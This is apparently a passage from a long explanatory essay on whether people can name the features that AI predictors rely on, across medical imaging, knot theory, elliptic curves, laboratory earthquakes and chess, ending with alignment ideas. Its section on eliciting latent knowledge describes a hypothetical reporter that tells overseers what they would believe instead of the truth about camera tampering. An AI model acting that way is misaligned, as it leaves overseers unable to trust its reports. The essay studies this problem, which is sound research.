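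The result could also plausibly be an artefact. Liu and colleagues warn that the type of blood tube and the delay before processing can change fragment sizes, and they cite a study in which the share of short fragments rose within half an hour of a meal. *Adapting Clinical Chemistry Plasma as a Source for Liquid Biopsies* found shorter fragments in tubes containing the anticoagulant heparin. Goodfire's ranking removes any change that affects all regions equally, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a delay, which lets white blood cells leak DNA into the sample and so could alter some regions more than others. Goodfire says its method cannot show whether fragment length reflects the disease or how the blood was collected.

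Goodfire's marketing is bolder. *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* presents the work as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Both companies gain if people believe this, because Prima Mente wants to sell tests and Goodfire wants to sell the method. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

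### How many of Glyph's features got a label

Glyph is a much larger, academic test. Its three autoencoders produced 4,285 features. Holland and colleagues tested each feature against 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after a scan. This made 604,185 comparisons, so they accepted a link only if its *p*-value was below 0.05/604,185. The team tried to label only the 397 features with at least one accepted link.

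| Source | Features found | Predictive features whose label passed | Average AUC of the whole embedding | Average AUC of the features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology reports | 3,315 | 88.6% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Laboratory results | 627 | higher than for CT scans | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CT scans | 343 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The features from the reports have the best labels but lost the most information. They keep about 59% of the embedding's signal above chance, (0.63 − 0.5) / (0.72 − 0.5), so the 88.6% figure describes features that had already lost about two-fifths of that signal. It is also unsurprising that a language model can describe these features, since they came from text.

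The figure for CT scans needs a different caution, because the language model received only radiologists' reports on the scans, not the scans themselves. A feature could therefore pass only if radiologists tended to mention whatever activates it. Merlin's developers had trained it on scans paired with such reports, which should have made a match more likely, but nearly half of the predictive features still failed.

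Of the 4,463 links between features and later diagnoses that passed the first test, 69.3% reappeared in other patients at the same Stanford hospital and 74.3% at a community hospital. Only 26.8% remained in the original data after the team adjusted for age, sex, weight and other factors, including related features. Many features seem to have been signs of general illness. Adding ten features per disease to risk markers from the medical literature raised the average AUC for 21 diseases from 0.749 to 0.774, with no significant gain for Alzheimer's.

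### Two features that no label fitted

The feature I76 predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, but automatic labeling failed. When radiologists looked at the scans that activated it most, they saw severely swollen loops of bowel full of fluid. Doctors already knew that a blocked bowel can let bacteria escape into the body. This finding already had a name, but the automatic method missed it because radiologists had not consistently written it down.

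I87 was linked to 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and 52 of those links remained after adjustment. It correlates with earlier gallbladder removal and, less strongly, with liver disease, but it still predicted many diagnoses when the researchers compared patients who were alike in both. To find which parts of the body the feature depends on, they hid small cubes within 15 scans and measured how far its activity fell. The activity depended mainly on the spleen, the liver, the first part of the small bowel, and the veins that carry blood from the spleen and gut to the liver. Holland and colleagues raise the possibility that Merlin has learned a sign of disease that doctors do not know about.

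A feature could also predict heart and lung disease by tracking injected dye, without representing any new anatomy. Before most of these scans, staff inject the dye and wait for it to reach those veins and organs. In a patient with a weak heart, the dye arrives late, which makes them look different. The team checked that 97% of the scans came from the right phase of the dye's passage, but timing can still vary between patients within a phase, and the team did not adjust for it.

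### Where labels can go wrong

Glyph labels a feature using the quarter of active patients in whom it is strongest, and the test seems to compare similarly strong cases with people in whom the feature is inactive. If so, the test leaves out the other three-quarters of active patients, even though the team includes them when calculating how well the feature predicts disease. A feature labelled "ascites", or fluid in the abdomen, could respond to fluid when it is strongly active and to blurred images when it is weakly active. It would still pass the test, and some of its link to disease could come from the blur.

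*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire study of language models, also uses two stricter tests of descriptions. One is to predict activity from the description (simulation), and the other is to create new inputs that match it. Predicting how active a feature will be in every patient would expose a label that fits only the extremes. Creating inputs is harder with scans, but an image generator could add the named finding to a healthy scan, much as counterfactual examples do, and researchers could then check whether the feature responds.

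Retraining an autoencoder can also change its features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. In one large test, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Glyph's team froze its autoencoders before applying them at other hospitals, so those results show that I87 can be measured and predicts disease elsewhere, but not that retraining would produce it again. Another training run might divide the same information differently and contain no I87. Checking this would take little computation, because each run takes at most 1,000 training steps.

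Results from other fields are hard to compare because researchers use different standards. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten features from CT and MRI images kept up to 87.8% of a model's performance. This measures how compact the features are, not whether their labels are right. Elana Simon and James Zou reported in 2024 that up to 2,548 features in one layer of the protein model ESM-2 matched known concepts such as binding sites, but there were only 143 such concepts. Goodfire reports that features of the genome model Evo 2 correspond to aspects of DNA's sequence, structure and function.

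The more features a model has, the more of them are likely to match known biology by chance. If each feature has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a particular cell type by luck, a model with 1,000 features should produce one false match on average, and a model with 10,000 should produce ten. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) accounts for this by sorting every model's features into the same number of groups before scoring them.

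Like the mugshot method, all these standards favour features that people already have words for. A feature that represented something new would count as a failure when checked against a protein database, and in Glyph it would look like noise or an artefact that happened to predict disease. The lack of a label is therefore weak evidence about whether a feature is real.

### An experiment for a feature without a label

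Researchers could find out whether I87 reflects biology before anyone can describe the feature. They would first scan the same patients twice within a few days, on different machines and with different delays after giving the dye. If I87 varied as much between scans of the same patient as it does between patients, it would mostly reflect how staff took the scan.

If the feature stayed stable, the next step would be to change the body and see whether the feature changes too. A randomised trial of a drug that lowers pressure in the veins leading to the liver would be a good choice, especially a trial with stored scans from before and after treatment. Researchers who did not know who received the drug would run the frozen autoencoder on every scan. Because treatment would have been assigned at random and both groups would have used the same scanners, a larger change in the treated group would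 have to come from the drug's effect on the body. If the groups did not differ, I87 could still be biological, because the drug might not affect what I87 measures.

Goodfire's 11 measurements could go through the same two stages. Technicians would first split each blood sample across different tubes and delays, then measure stored blood from a randomised trial of an Alzheimer's drug. Liu and colleagues also ask for evidence from enzyme measurements or interventions before anyone explains what a fragment pattern means. Laboratories can block or remove DNA-cutting enzymes in animals to see how the fragments change, but this would not show whether the same thing happens in people with Alzheimer's.

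## How often attempts to name the features succeed

A Glyph label passes if a language model can use it to sort 30 of 40 patients correctly. That is a much easier standard than knowing why a feature predicts disease, so a count of successes means little without saying which kind of success it counts. There are four rungs:

1. Stated: someone describes a feature well enough for another person to find or measure it.
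2. Confirmed: the feature predicts the outcome in data that nobody used to find it.
3. Compared: researchers know how much of the model's accuracy the feature achieves on its own.
4. Explained: an experiment supports a mechanism that links the feature to the outcome. In mathematics, a proof does this job.

A feature counts as "compared" even if it achieves only a tenth of the model's accuracy, so the share of accuracy it achieves matters more than the level it is assigned. The best examples of explained features come from mathematics and from a laboratory imitation of an earthquake.

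### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe it with invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Nobody knew of a link between the signature and the geometric invariants.

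Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, against 25% for guessing. The team then calculated how strongly the network's error *L* responded to each input *x*ᵢ:

importance of input *i* = average of |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ| over all the knots

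Saliency maps use similar arithmetic, but *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) points out that this network had only about a dozen inputs. Each already had a name. The three inputs that stood out describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. λ is the length of a loop that runs along the strand, and the real and imaginary parts of the complex number μ give the size and direction of a loop around the strand. A network given only these three numbers did as well as the original.

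The mathematicians combined λ and μ into a new quantity, the natural slope, defined as λRe(μ)/|μ|², where Re(μ) is the real part of μ. The slope tends to be close to twice the signature. For one knot, λ is 27.723 and μ is −1.284 + 0.515*i*, so the slope is −18.6, while twice the signature is −16. A simple linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the network.

The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could not exceed a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. Several large datasets supported it, including one of about 1.7 million knots. Then the mathematicians deliberately built unusual knots out of braids, and some of these broke the rule. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved a corrected version:

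|2 × signature − slope| < *c* × volume / *r*³

Here *c* is a constant and *r* measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest point. Medical researchers can rarely test a feature this severely, because they cannot create patients with the exact characteristics a test requires.

### Waves in the elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*. Its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are, and a curve of rank 0 has only finitely many. For any prime number *p*, mathematicians can also count the equation's solutions using only remainders after division by *p*. The number *a*ₚ measures how far this count is from a typical value.

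*Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how simple models learned to predict a curve's rank from its list of *a*ₚ values. To see what separated the ranks, the researchers averaged *a*ₚ over many curves of similar complexity, keeping odd and even ranks apart. The averages rose and fell in waves as *p* increased, rather than showing the steady bias the researchers had expected. Waves from separate sets of curves lined up after rescaling. Experts told the team that mathematicians could have spotted these "murmurations" in data from the 1950s. Mathematicians have since proved theorems about them in related objects.

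The most accurate networks seem to rely mainly on something like the Mestre–Nagao sum instead, a known formula for estimating rank. In *Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) trained networks that predicted rank correctly for 98.3% to 99.8% of curves. Early in training, the importance of each prime followed murmuration-like waves. Later it declined smoothly, much like the weights in the Mestre–Nagao sum. The evidence is weaker for the finished networks, because adding up the importances reproduced the networks' choices early in training but approximated them poorly later.

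Bieri and colleagues do not report how well murmurations alone would predict rank. Murmurations have been confirmed, and proofs partly explain them, but their predictive accuracy has never been compared with the model's. The evidence for Delavari and colleagues' retinal features has a similar gap.

### The sound of a fault about to slip

Geophysicists imitate earthquakes by pushing a block between layers of granular material, which makes it slip suddenly and repeatedly. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict the time until the next slip from a short recording of the sound the material gave off. Its *R*² was 0.89, compared with 0.3 for a model that used only the regular spacing of the slips. The predictions worked even long before a slip, when the only sound was a faint signal that researchers had assumed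 was noise. The team thinks the signal comes from grains creaking and shifting.

The model's inputs were about 100 statistics of the sound, such as its average and variance. Variance, which is proportional to the sound's power, was the strongest single predictor early in the cycle. In *Estimating Fault Friction from Seismic Signals in the Laboratory* (Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues, 2017), a model predicted the fault's friction with an *R*² above 0.9 from many statistics and 0.82 from power alone.

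The relation between power and friction also held at different pressures. When the researchers divided power by the cube of the pressure, the curves for four pressures coincided. They could roughly derive this exponent of 3. The energy stored where grains touch grows with pressure with an exponent of 5/3, and slips become more frequent in proportion to pressure, so the combined exponent is 8/3, or nearly 3. Hulbert, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues again found that power was by far the best predictor for faults that slip slowly, in *Estimating the Physical State of a Laboratory Slow Slipping Fault* (2018).

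In *Acoustic Energy Release During the Laboratory Seismic Cycle*, Bolton, Shreedharan and colleagues (2020) then varied the speed, pressure and grain size. The energy released in a slip grew with the drop in stress, which fits existing theories of friction. Scientists can therefore name the feature in the laboratory and relate it to known physics. In *An exponential build-up in seismic energy suggests a months-long nucleation*, Hulbert, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues (2020) found a similar rise in power before slow slips in Cascadia, on North America's Pacific coast. Slow slips release their energy gradually, so this finding does not show that ordinary earthquakes can be forecast.

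### Two fingerprint networks

Forensic examiners generally assumed that prints from different fingers of the same person were too dissimilar to be linked. In 2024, Gabe Guo and colleagues trained a network that could tell, better than chance, whether prints from different fingers belonged to the same person. They found that the angle of the ridges, especially near the centre of the print, accounted for much of the similarity. The ridge endings and forks that examiners compare were almost useless for this task.

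Another network predicts sex from a fingerprint. In *Application of Convolutional Neural Network for Fingerprint-Based Prediction*, three crime scene investigators studied its heat maps and concluded that it relied on ridge density, which is higher in women. The network was right 79.2% of the time, and the investigators were right 65% of the time on 20 prints. Their explanation rests only on a reading of heat maps. Ridge density is easy to measure, so the next step would be to test how well it predicts sex on its own and whether it correlates with the network's scores.

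### One measure in place of a breast cancer model

Mirai is a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from four mammograms, two of each breast. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether Mirai relies on differences between the breasts. Some public collections contain images of only one breast, so the team used mirror images for the other, and Mirai rated every patient low-risk. It still predicted low risk when the team mirrored images from complete examinations, even for women with lesions that needed attention.

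This is better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed one thing and saw the score change. They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai. It keeps the first part of Mirai, which converts each picture into a grid of numbers, and replaces the rest with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The largest difference in each pair of views sets the risk score.

AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. AsymMirai therefore kept 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 76% at five years. But the two models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.7, so they share about half their variation. The models can be similarly accurate while disagreeing about many patients, and Donnelly and colleagues accept that Mirai also uses other information.

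"The difference between left and right" also only partly names what AsymMirai uses. AsymMirai subtracts the network's internal numbers, which a radiologist cannot measure, and an implant or a badly positioned breast can mislead it. The difference in breast volume is an older, simpler measure. *Breast asymmetry and predisposition to breast cancer* compared volumes on mammograms taken an average of six years before a tumour appeared, and found larger differences in women who later developed cancer. Researchers can measure volume without a network, so they could check how much of AsymMirai's accuracy it achieves.

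A model can recover most of another model's accuracy without recovering most of the information in the images. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) describes a newer model that scored higher than both Mirai and AsymMirai at every time horizon in two collections.

### The cases side by side

Figures in the table are AUCs unless marked otherwise. The last column gives the named feature's advantage over guessing as a share of the model's advantage.

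| Predictor | Named feature | Highest rung | Feature alone | Model | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature of a knot | natural slope | explained | 78% right | 78% right | all |
| Friction on a laboratory fault | power of the sound | explained | *R*² 0.82 | *R*² above 0.9 | up to 91% |
| Rank of an elliptic curve | murmurations | confirmed, with proofs for related objects | not measured | 98.3% to 99.8% right | unknown |
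| Survival from bowel cancer, two groups | tumour cells beside fat | compared | 0.661 and 0.682 | 0.698 and 0.686 | 81% and 98% |
| Breast cancer within one and five years | left–right difference | compared | 0.79 and 0.66 | 0.84 and 0.71 | 85% and 76% |
| Judges' decisions, from mugshots | well-groomed and heavy-faced | compared | 0.553 | 0.625 | 42% |
| Sudden cardiac death | slurred downstroke in lead aVL | compared | 0.58 | 0.84 | 24% |
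| Sex from the retina, Vancouver network | five differences in vessels and brightness | confirmed | 0.62 to 0.65, estimated | 0.66 to 0.73 | uncertain |
| Alzheimer's disease from blood DNA | fragment length | confirmed | 0.78 | no comparable figure | unknown |
| Sex from the retina, StylEx | more visible vessels in the choroid | stated | not measured | 0.94 | unknown |
| Sex from fingerprints | ridge density | stated | not measured | 79.2% right | unknown |
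| Race from X-rays | none | none | none | above 0.95 | none |
| Knee pain | none | none | none | *R*² 0.16 | none |
| Death within a year, from normal-looking ECGs | none | none | none | 0.85 | none |

The shares based on AUC make the names look more successful than they are, as they did for the slur. The mugshot study also included an experiment, but it used online workers instead of judges, so its features only reach the "compared" level.

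Eleven of the 14 rows contain a name, but this is not a success rate. These cases became known largely because somebody found something, and teams that find nothing have little to publish. An empty row can also mean that few people have tried. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose the predictors before knowing the results. For example, they could pick 50 published models at random and spend the same effort on each.

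Some studies report how many of their candidates passed evaluation. Delavari and colleagues predicted 14 retinal differences, of which nine passed the first test and five passed the second. The StylEx panel left three of its 15 attributes as new or unresolved. Glyph's labels passed for 52.5% of the predictive features from CT scans.

Averaging these figures would make no sense, since finding a difference that reappears in new patients is much harder than finding a phrase a language model can apply. The retinal count is the most useful for judging a new claim, because nearly half of the differences that passed one test failed the next.

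### Why some features were easier to name

In the knot and laboratory fault cases, every input had a name before training began. Scientists had little left to name once a program had ranked the inputs, though they were surprised by which ones mattered. These models used links that scientists had not recognised, but they had no unnamed features, so they are weak evidence that people can name whatever a network detects in raw pixels.

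A short list of inputs makes features easier to name but is not essential. The researchers who proved the knot theorem also proved one about polynomials that belong to pairs of permutations. The inputs were graphs with as many as 360,000 nodes, but mathematicians already had labels for the edges. The researchers withheld the labels from the network, then found that one kind of edge was unusually common in the parts of the graphs that most affected its predictions.

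Having ideas that were easy to test also helped researchers name the features. Mathematicians can calculate the slope of a million knots, and the laboratory fault slipped about every 12 seconds. By contrast, testing a new idea about sudden cardiac death requires thousands of patients and at least a year of follow-up.

The predictors whose features remain unnamed work from pixels or voltages, which mean nothing individually. In X-rays, the information about race is also spread across many parts of the image, so researchers cannot isolate it by covering one region.

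The bowel cancer network also started from pixels, but sorting its image squares into groups gave pathologists a short list to examine. Making a short list may therefore work almost as well as starting with one, if people recognise what is on it.

### Testing whether an explanation fits the model

The feature researchers name may not be the one the model uses. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue that a heat map is a measurement, whereas an explanation is a description in words that predicts the model's output. They say an explanation should also be open to criticism and hard to change without ruining its predictions. They add that researchers rarely test explanations further after proposing them.

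Schirris and colleagues also tested a network that predicts risk from bowel cancer slides. Its developers' analyses suggested that aggressive tumour cells and invasion of fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. Schirris and colleagues slid a small window across the tissue to bring in one feature at a time. The score rose very consistently as fat mixed with tumour cells entered the window. But healthy glands, which should have lowered the score, often raised it, and immune cells sometimes did too.

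These trials are quick, but they don't isolate a single change, because shifting the window to bring something in on one side removes something else on the other. Even so, the first checks cast doubt on two of the three parts of a plausible explanation. The third part, tumour cells beside fat, held up, and it is the same sign that pathologists had learned from Google's network.

The team also measured how well whole explanations predict the network's score. A language model received a description of a tissue sample and an explanation, then predicted whether the score was high or low.

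| Explanation | AUC, all 132 samples | AUC, 29 samples with extreme scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Tumour cells raise the score, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The nonsense about camels is a useful baseline, and other studies would benefit from including one like it. The detailed explanation did hardly any better than the crude one, so its extra medical vocabulary added almost no measurable improvement. This may be partly because the language model, GPT-4o, often misreads medical images.

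### What a correct explanation leaves open

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even an explanation that fits the model perfectly does not show how nature works. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Establishing either does not involve checking whether the model reaches its answers the way nature produces the outcome.

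The hardest practical case is a confounder that is present everywhere. If sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table, a network that detects the disease and one that detects the posture will give identical predictions in every hospital. External validation therefore cannot distinguish them, and collecting more patients of the same kind won't help. Posture would count as confirmed, and even as compared, with all of the posture network's accuracy recovered.

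An image of a sick patient lying the way healthy patients do would show whether the network detects the disease or the patient's position. To get one, researchers would have to edit an existing image or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Both methods require knowledge about the disease or the ward that they cannot get from the network.

The argument applies even to a model that is always right without relying on any confounder. One program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by adding them in turn, and another by calculating *n*(*n* + 1)/2. They always give the same answer, but even a perfect description of the second program does not describe the steps in the first.

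Researchers could build known causes into the model so that a faithful explanation has to describe them. Oh and Jin argue that the researchers could not then claim to have discovered the causal structure in the model, because they would have supplied it themselves.

This seems right, but the point is narrow. Oh and Jin acknowledge that scientists seldom claim a mechanism from an explanation alone, and that explanations can suggest hypotheses when outside evidence makes them plausible. The proposed link between the slurred heartbeat and scarred heart muscle is one such hypothesis. A more faithful explanation could show how much the network uses the slur, but not whether scarring causes it.

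## What these predictors show about translating the concepts of more capable AI

Unnamed features are also a small example of a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. If an AI system models the world in concepts that people lack, they may be unable to translate what it has learned into terms they can check. When this happens in medicine, doctors have a useful score they cannot explain. Alignment researchers worry about systems that make plans, because people might approve a disastrous plan if they cannot understand what the system predicts will happen.

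### Information that nobody can check

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, calls the hard part of this problem "inaccessible information". If a model predicts what Alice will say, researchers can test the prediction by waiting for her to speak. The model may predict her words by representing her thoughts, but nobody can check its answers about her thoughts in the same way. Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable facts would also report it correctly.

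Christiano worries less about scientific theories, which are usually simple enough to state, than about things that resemble intuition. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but have no argument except that such feelings have been right before. Similarly, the main reason to trust Google's retinal network is its score on test photographs.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned the worry into a precise problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system chooses its actions with a predictor, which takes in a camera recording and a planned series of actions and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But a thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there.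 A predictor that gets this video right presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its internal numbers, and the problem is how to extract that information from the predictor.

An obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal numbers to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal numbers into the terms of the question. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

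The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, so they have the same training error on those questions. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. The two disagree only when people are fooled, which is when people need the reporter.

The report considers several ways to favour the translator and finds a possible counterexample to most of them. One is to penalise complicated reporters during training, because a human simulator must contain a whole model of how a person reasons. But if the predictor's model of the world is vast, translating it could be more complicated than imitating a person. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also earn that reward by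 using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe.

These are worst-case arguments. They show that a training method could produce the wrong reporter, without showing how often it would.

The same distinction arises in medicine. A network trained on radiologists' grades of knee X-rays learns to output the grade a radiologist would give, even when that grade is wrong. Pierson and colleagues avoided this by training their network on patients' own pain scores, but in the vault example nobody can supply an equivalent label for the cases that matter.

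### Learning from a model without letting it act

Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the inside of neural networks, has a more hopeful idea, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up as "microscope AI". Developers would train a powerful predictive model but never let it act. Researchers would examine its internal workings to see what it had learned about the world, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions.

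The knot theorem is a small success of this kind, since mathematicians no longer need the network that led them to it. The slurred heartbeat is only a partial success, because a doctor who learned to recognize the slur and stopped using the network would lose most of the network's accuracy.

Microscope AI requires people to learn the model's concepts themselves. The reporter requires less of them. To reject a plan for the vault, they need only a true answer about the diamond, and don't need to understand how the tampering works or how the predictor represents it.

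The retinal network answers a question in ordinary terms, whether a retina is a man's or a woman's, although nobody understands most of the features behind the answer. Unnamed features are therefore a direct problem for microscope AI, but a reporter could be truthful while relying on them. However, Google's team had a reliable label for every photograph, and people lack such labels in the vault.

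### The case for optimism

Optimists start from the premise that capable learners tend to arrive at the same categories because the world itself favours them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose *X* is every detail of some system and *Y* is anything far away that the system affects. A good abstraction is a short summary *f*(*X*) for which

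*P*(*Y* | *X*) ≈ *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

so that someone who has the summary gains almost nothing from the remaining details. The temperature and pressure of a gas are a summary of this kind. Wentworth makes three separate claims: that most physical systems have short summaries, that many different kinds of learner find roughly the same ones, and that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

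In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the "platonic representation" hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They compared which items different networks represent as similar, and found that better language models matched image models more closely. The match was still weak, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open how much of the gap was noise.

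The second premise is that the named features are instances of this convergence. Tumour cells beside fat are the best medical example, since a network and a group of pathologists arrived at similar features independently. Another example is AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could still be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's internal numbers.

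But human concepts were harder to recover from the deeper layers of another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) recovered concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers. If half the positions contain a concept, 50% is no better than guessing. They conclude that the network drifts towards "alien representations" as it works out its move.

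The network could also just be discarding information it no longer needs, because its last layers only have to choose a move. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* notes that the same network plays much closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. A network that depends so heavily on familiar positions may never have learned very general concepts, so it is a poor guide to what more capable systems will learn.

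The retinal results are weak evidence for or against Wentworth's hypothesis. A natural abstraction summarises whatever affects many other things, and a faint difference in brightness around the fovea may affect almost nothing else. A network trained to predict sex would still use that difference. Researchers could therefore fail to name it for decades even if every capable learner shared our concepts of trees, diseases and diamonds.

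### The case for pessimism

Pessimists point out that even small networks built for a single task use features that nobody can name. The features that people have named often account for only a small part of a network's advantage over guessing. A system that models whole companies or governments would presumably contain far more to translate.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways in which an AI's concepts could differ from ours. It might reason at a lower level, about atoms instead of objects, or at a higher level, predicting how a society will change from principles that never mention individual people. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, which fit neither description and may have no short explanation. A score that adds up hundreds of weak cues would be a small example, though nobody has shown that any of the medical networks works that way.

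Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that better models would not make the problem go away. They accept that the gap between people and machines may have seemed to narrow as models approached human ability, but they expect it to widen once machines exceed that ability, because people cannot yet do what such machines do. This seems right about where people would start, but it leaves open whether they could catch up if taught.

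### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to translate AlphaZero's chess concepts for human experts. Chess is a better test of translation than retinal images in one respect, because a grandmaster who misses an idea can still see everything on the board that AlphaZero can.

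The team began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the system, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there late in its training. For each position, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. It then looked for a concept vector *v*, a direction in the network's internal numbers, by solving in outline:

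minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers at move *t* of the better and worse lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. The solution is a direction that uses few of the internal numbers and is more active throughout the better line than the worse one.

Many vectors found this way stand for familiar ideas, or for something that applies to only one position, so the team filtered them in two stages. First, it trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on new ones, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Then it checked whether each remaining vector was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. About one candidate in 57 passed both stages.

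Four grandmasters who had won world championship titles each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The puzzles had no labels or descriptions.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
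| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain would still be more than twice the error, so some improvement is probably real.

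It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge. As a control, the team also trained the weaker version of AlphaZero on randomly chosen positions and found that it improved less, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. They reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious.

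The team kept only concepts that another machine could learn from examples, so the grandmasters' progress provides little evidence about the 97.6% that failed that test. Some of those were probably noise, but others could be useful ideas that are hard to teach.

The method doesn't produce a description in words either. In one puzzle, AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, although most players would attack the exposed black king. In another, it provokes a small pawn move that makes a queen sacrifice work later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the sacrifice roughly as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, and admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. One grandmaster called a plan from the same concept "not natural". Nobody has tested whether another player could find the moves from the description alone.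 The grandmasters learned from examples, as people did when they practised on retinal photographs.

The post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* connects this work to eliciting latent knowledge and reports Collin Burns's argument that methods for finding concepts without labels should keep working on superhuman systems. The chess study gives some support for this argument, but only in a domain where a strong engine can check the answer.

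Go provides evidence on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which human play improved after superhuman Go programs arrived, as players broke away from traditional strategies. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than people can but has not given them new intuitions about proteins. The paper argues that a machine's strategy can spread among people only if they can recognise that it is better and learn it from one another. Go meets both conditions unusually well, because anyone can try a new move and see who wins.

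### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that people and models share new words. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time they mentioned one, but would find it hard to build on the idea with words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also argue that using a new word reminds researchers that a model's concept may differ from the nearest human one. For example, a part of a network that responds to positive reviews may not match what people mean by positive feeling.

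In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by adding an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the team trained only the new word's list until a request for "a [new word] answer" produced the intended kind of answer.

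Then they asked the model what the word meant. To check its description, they replaced the word in the request with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

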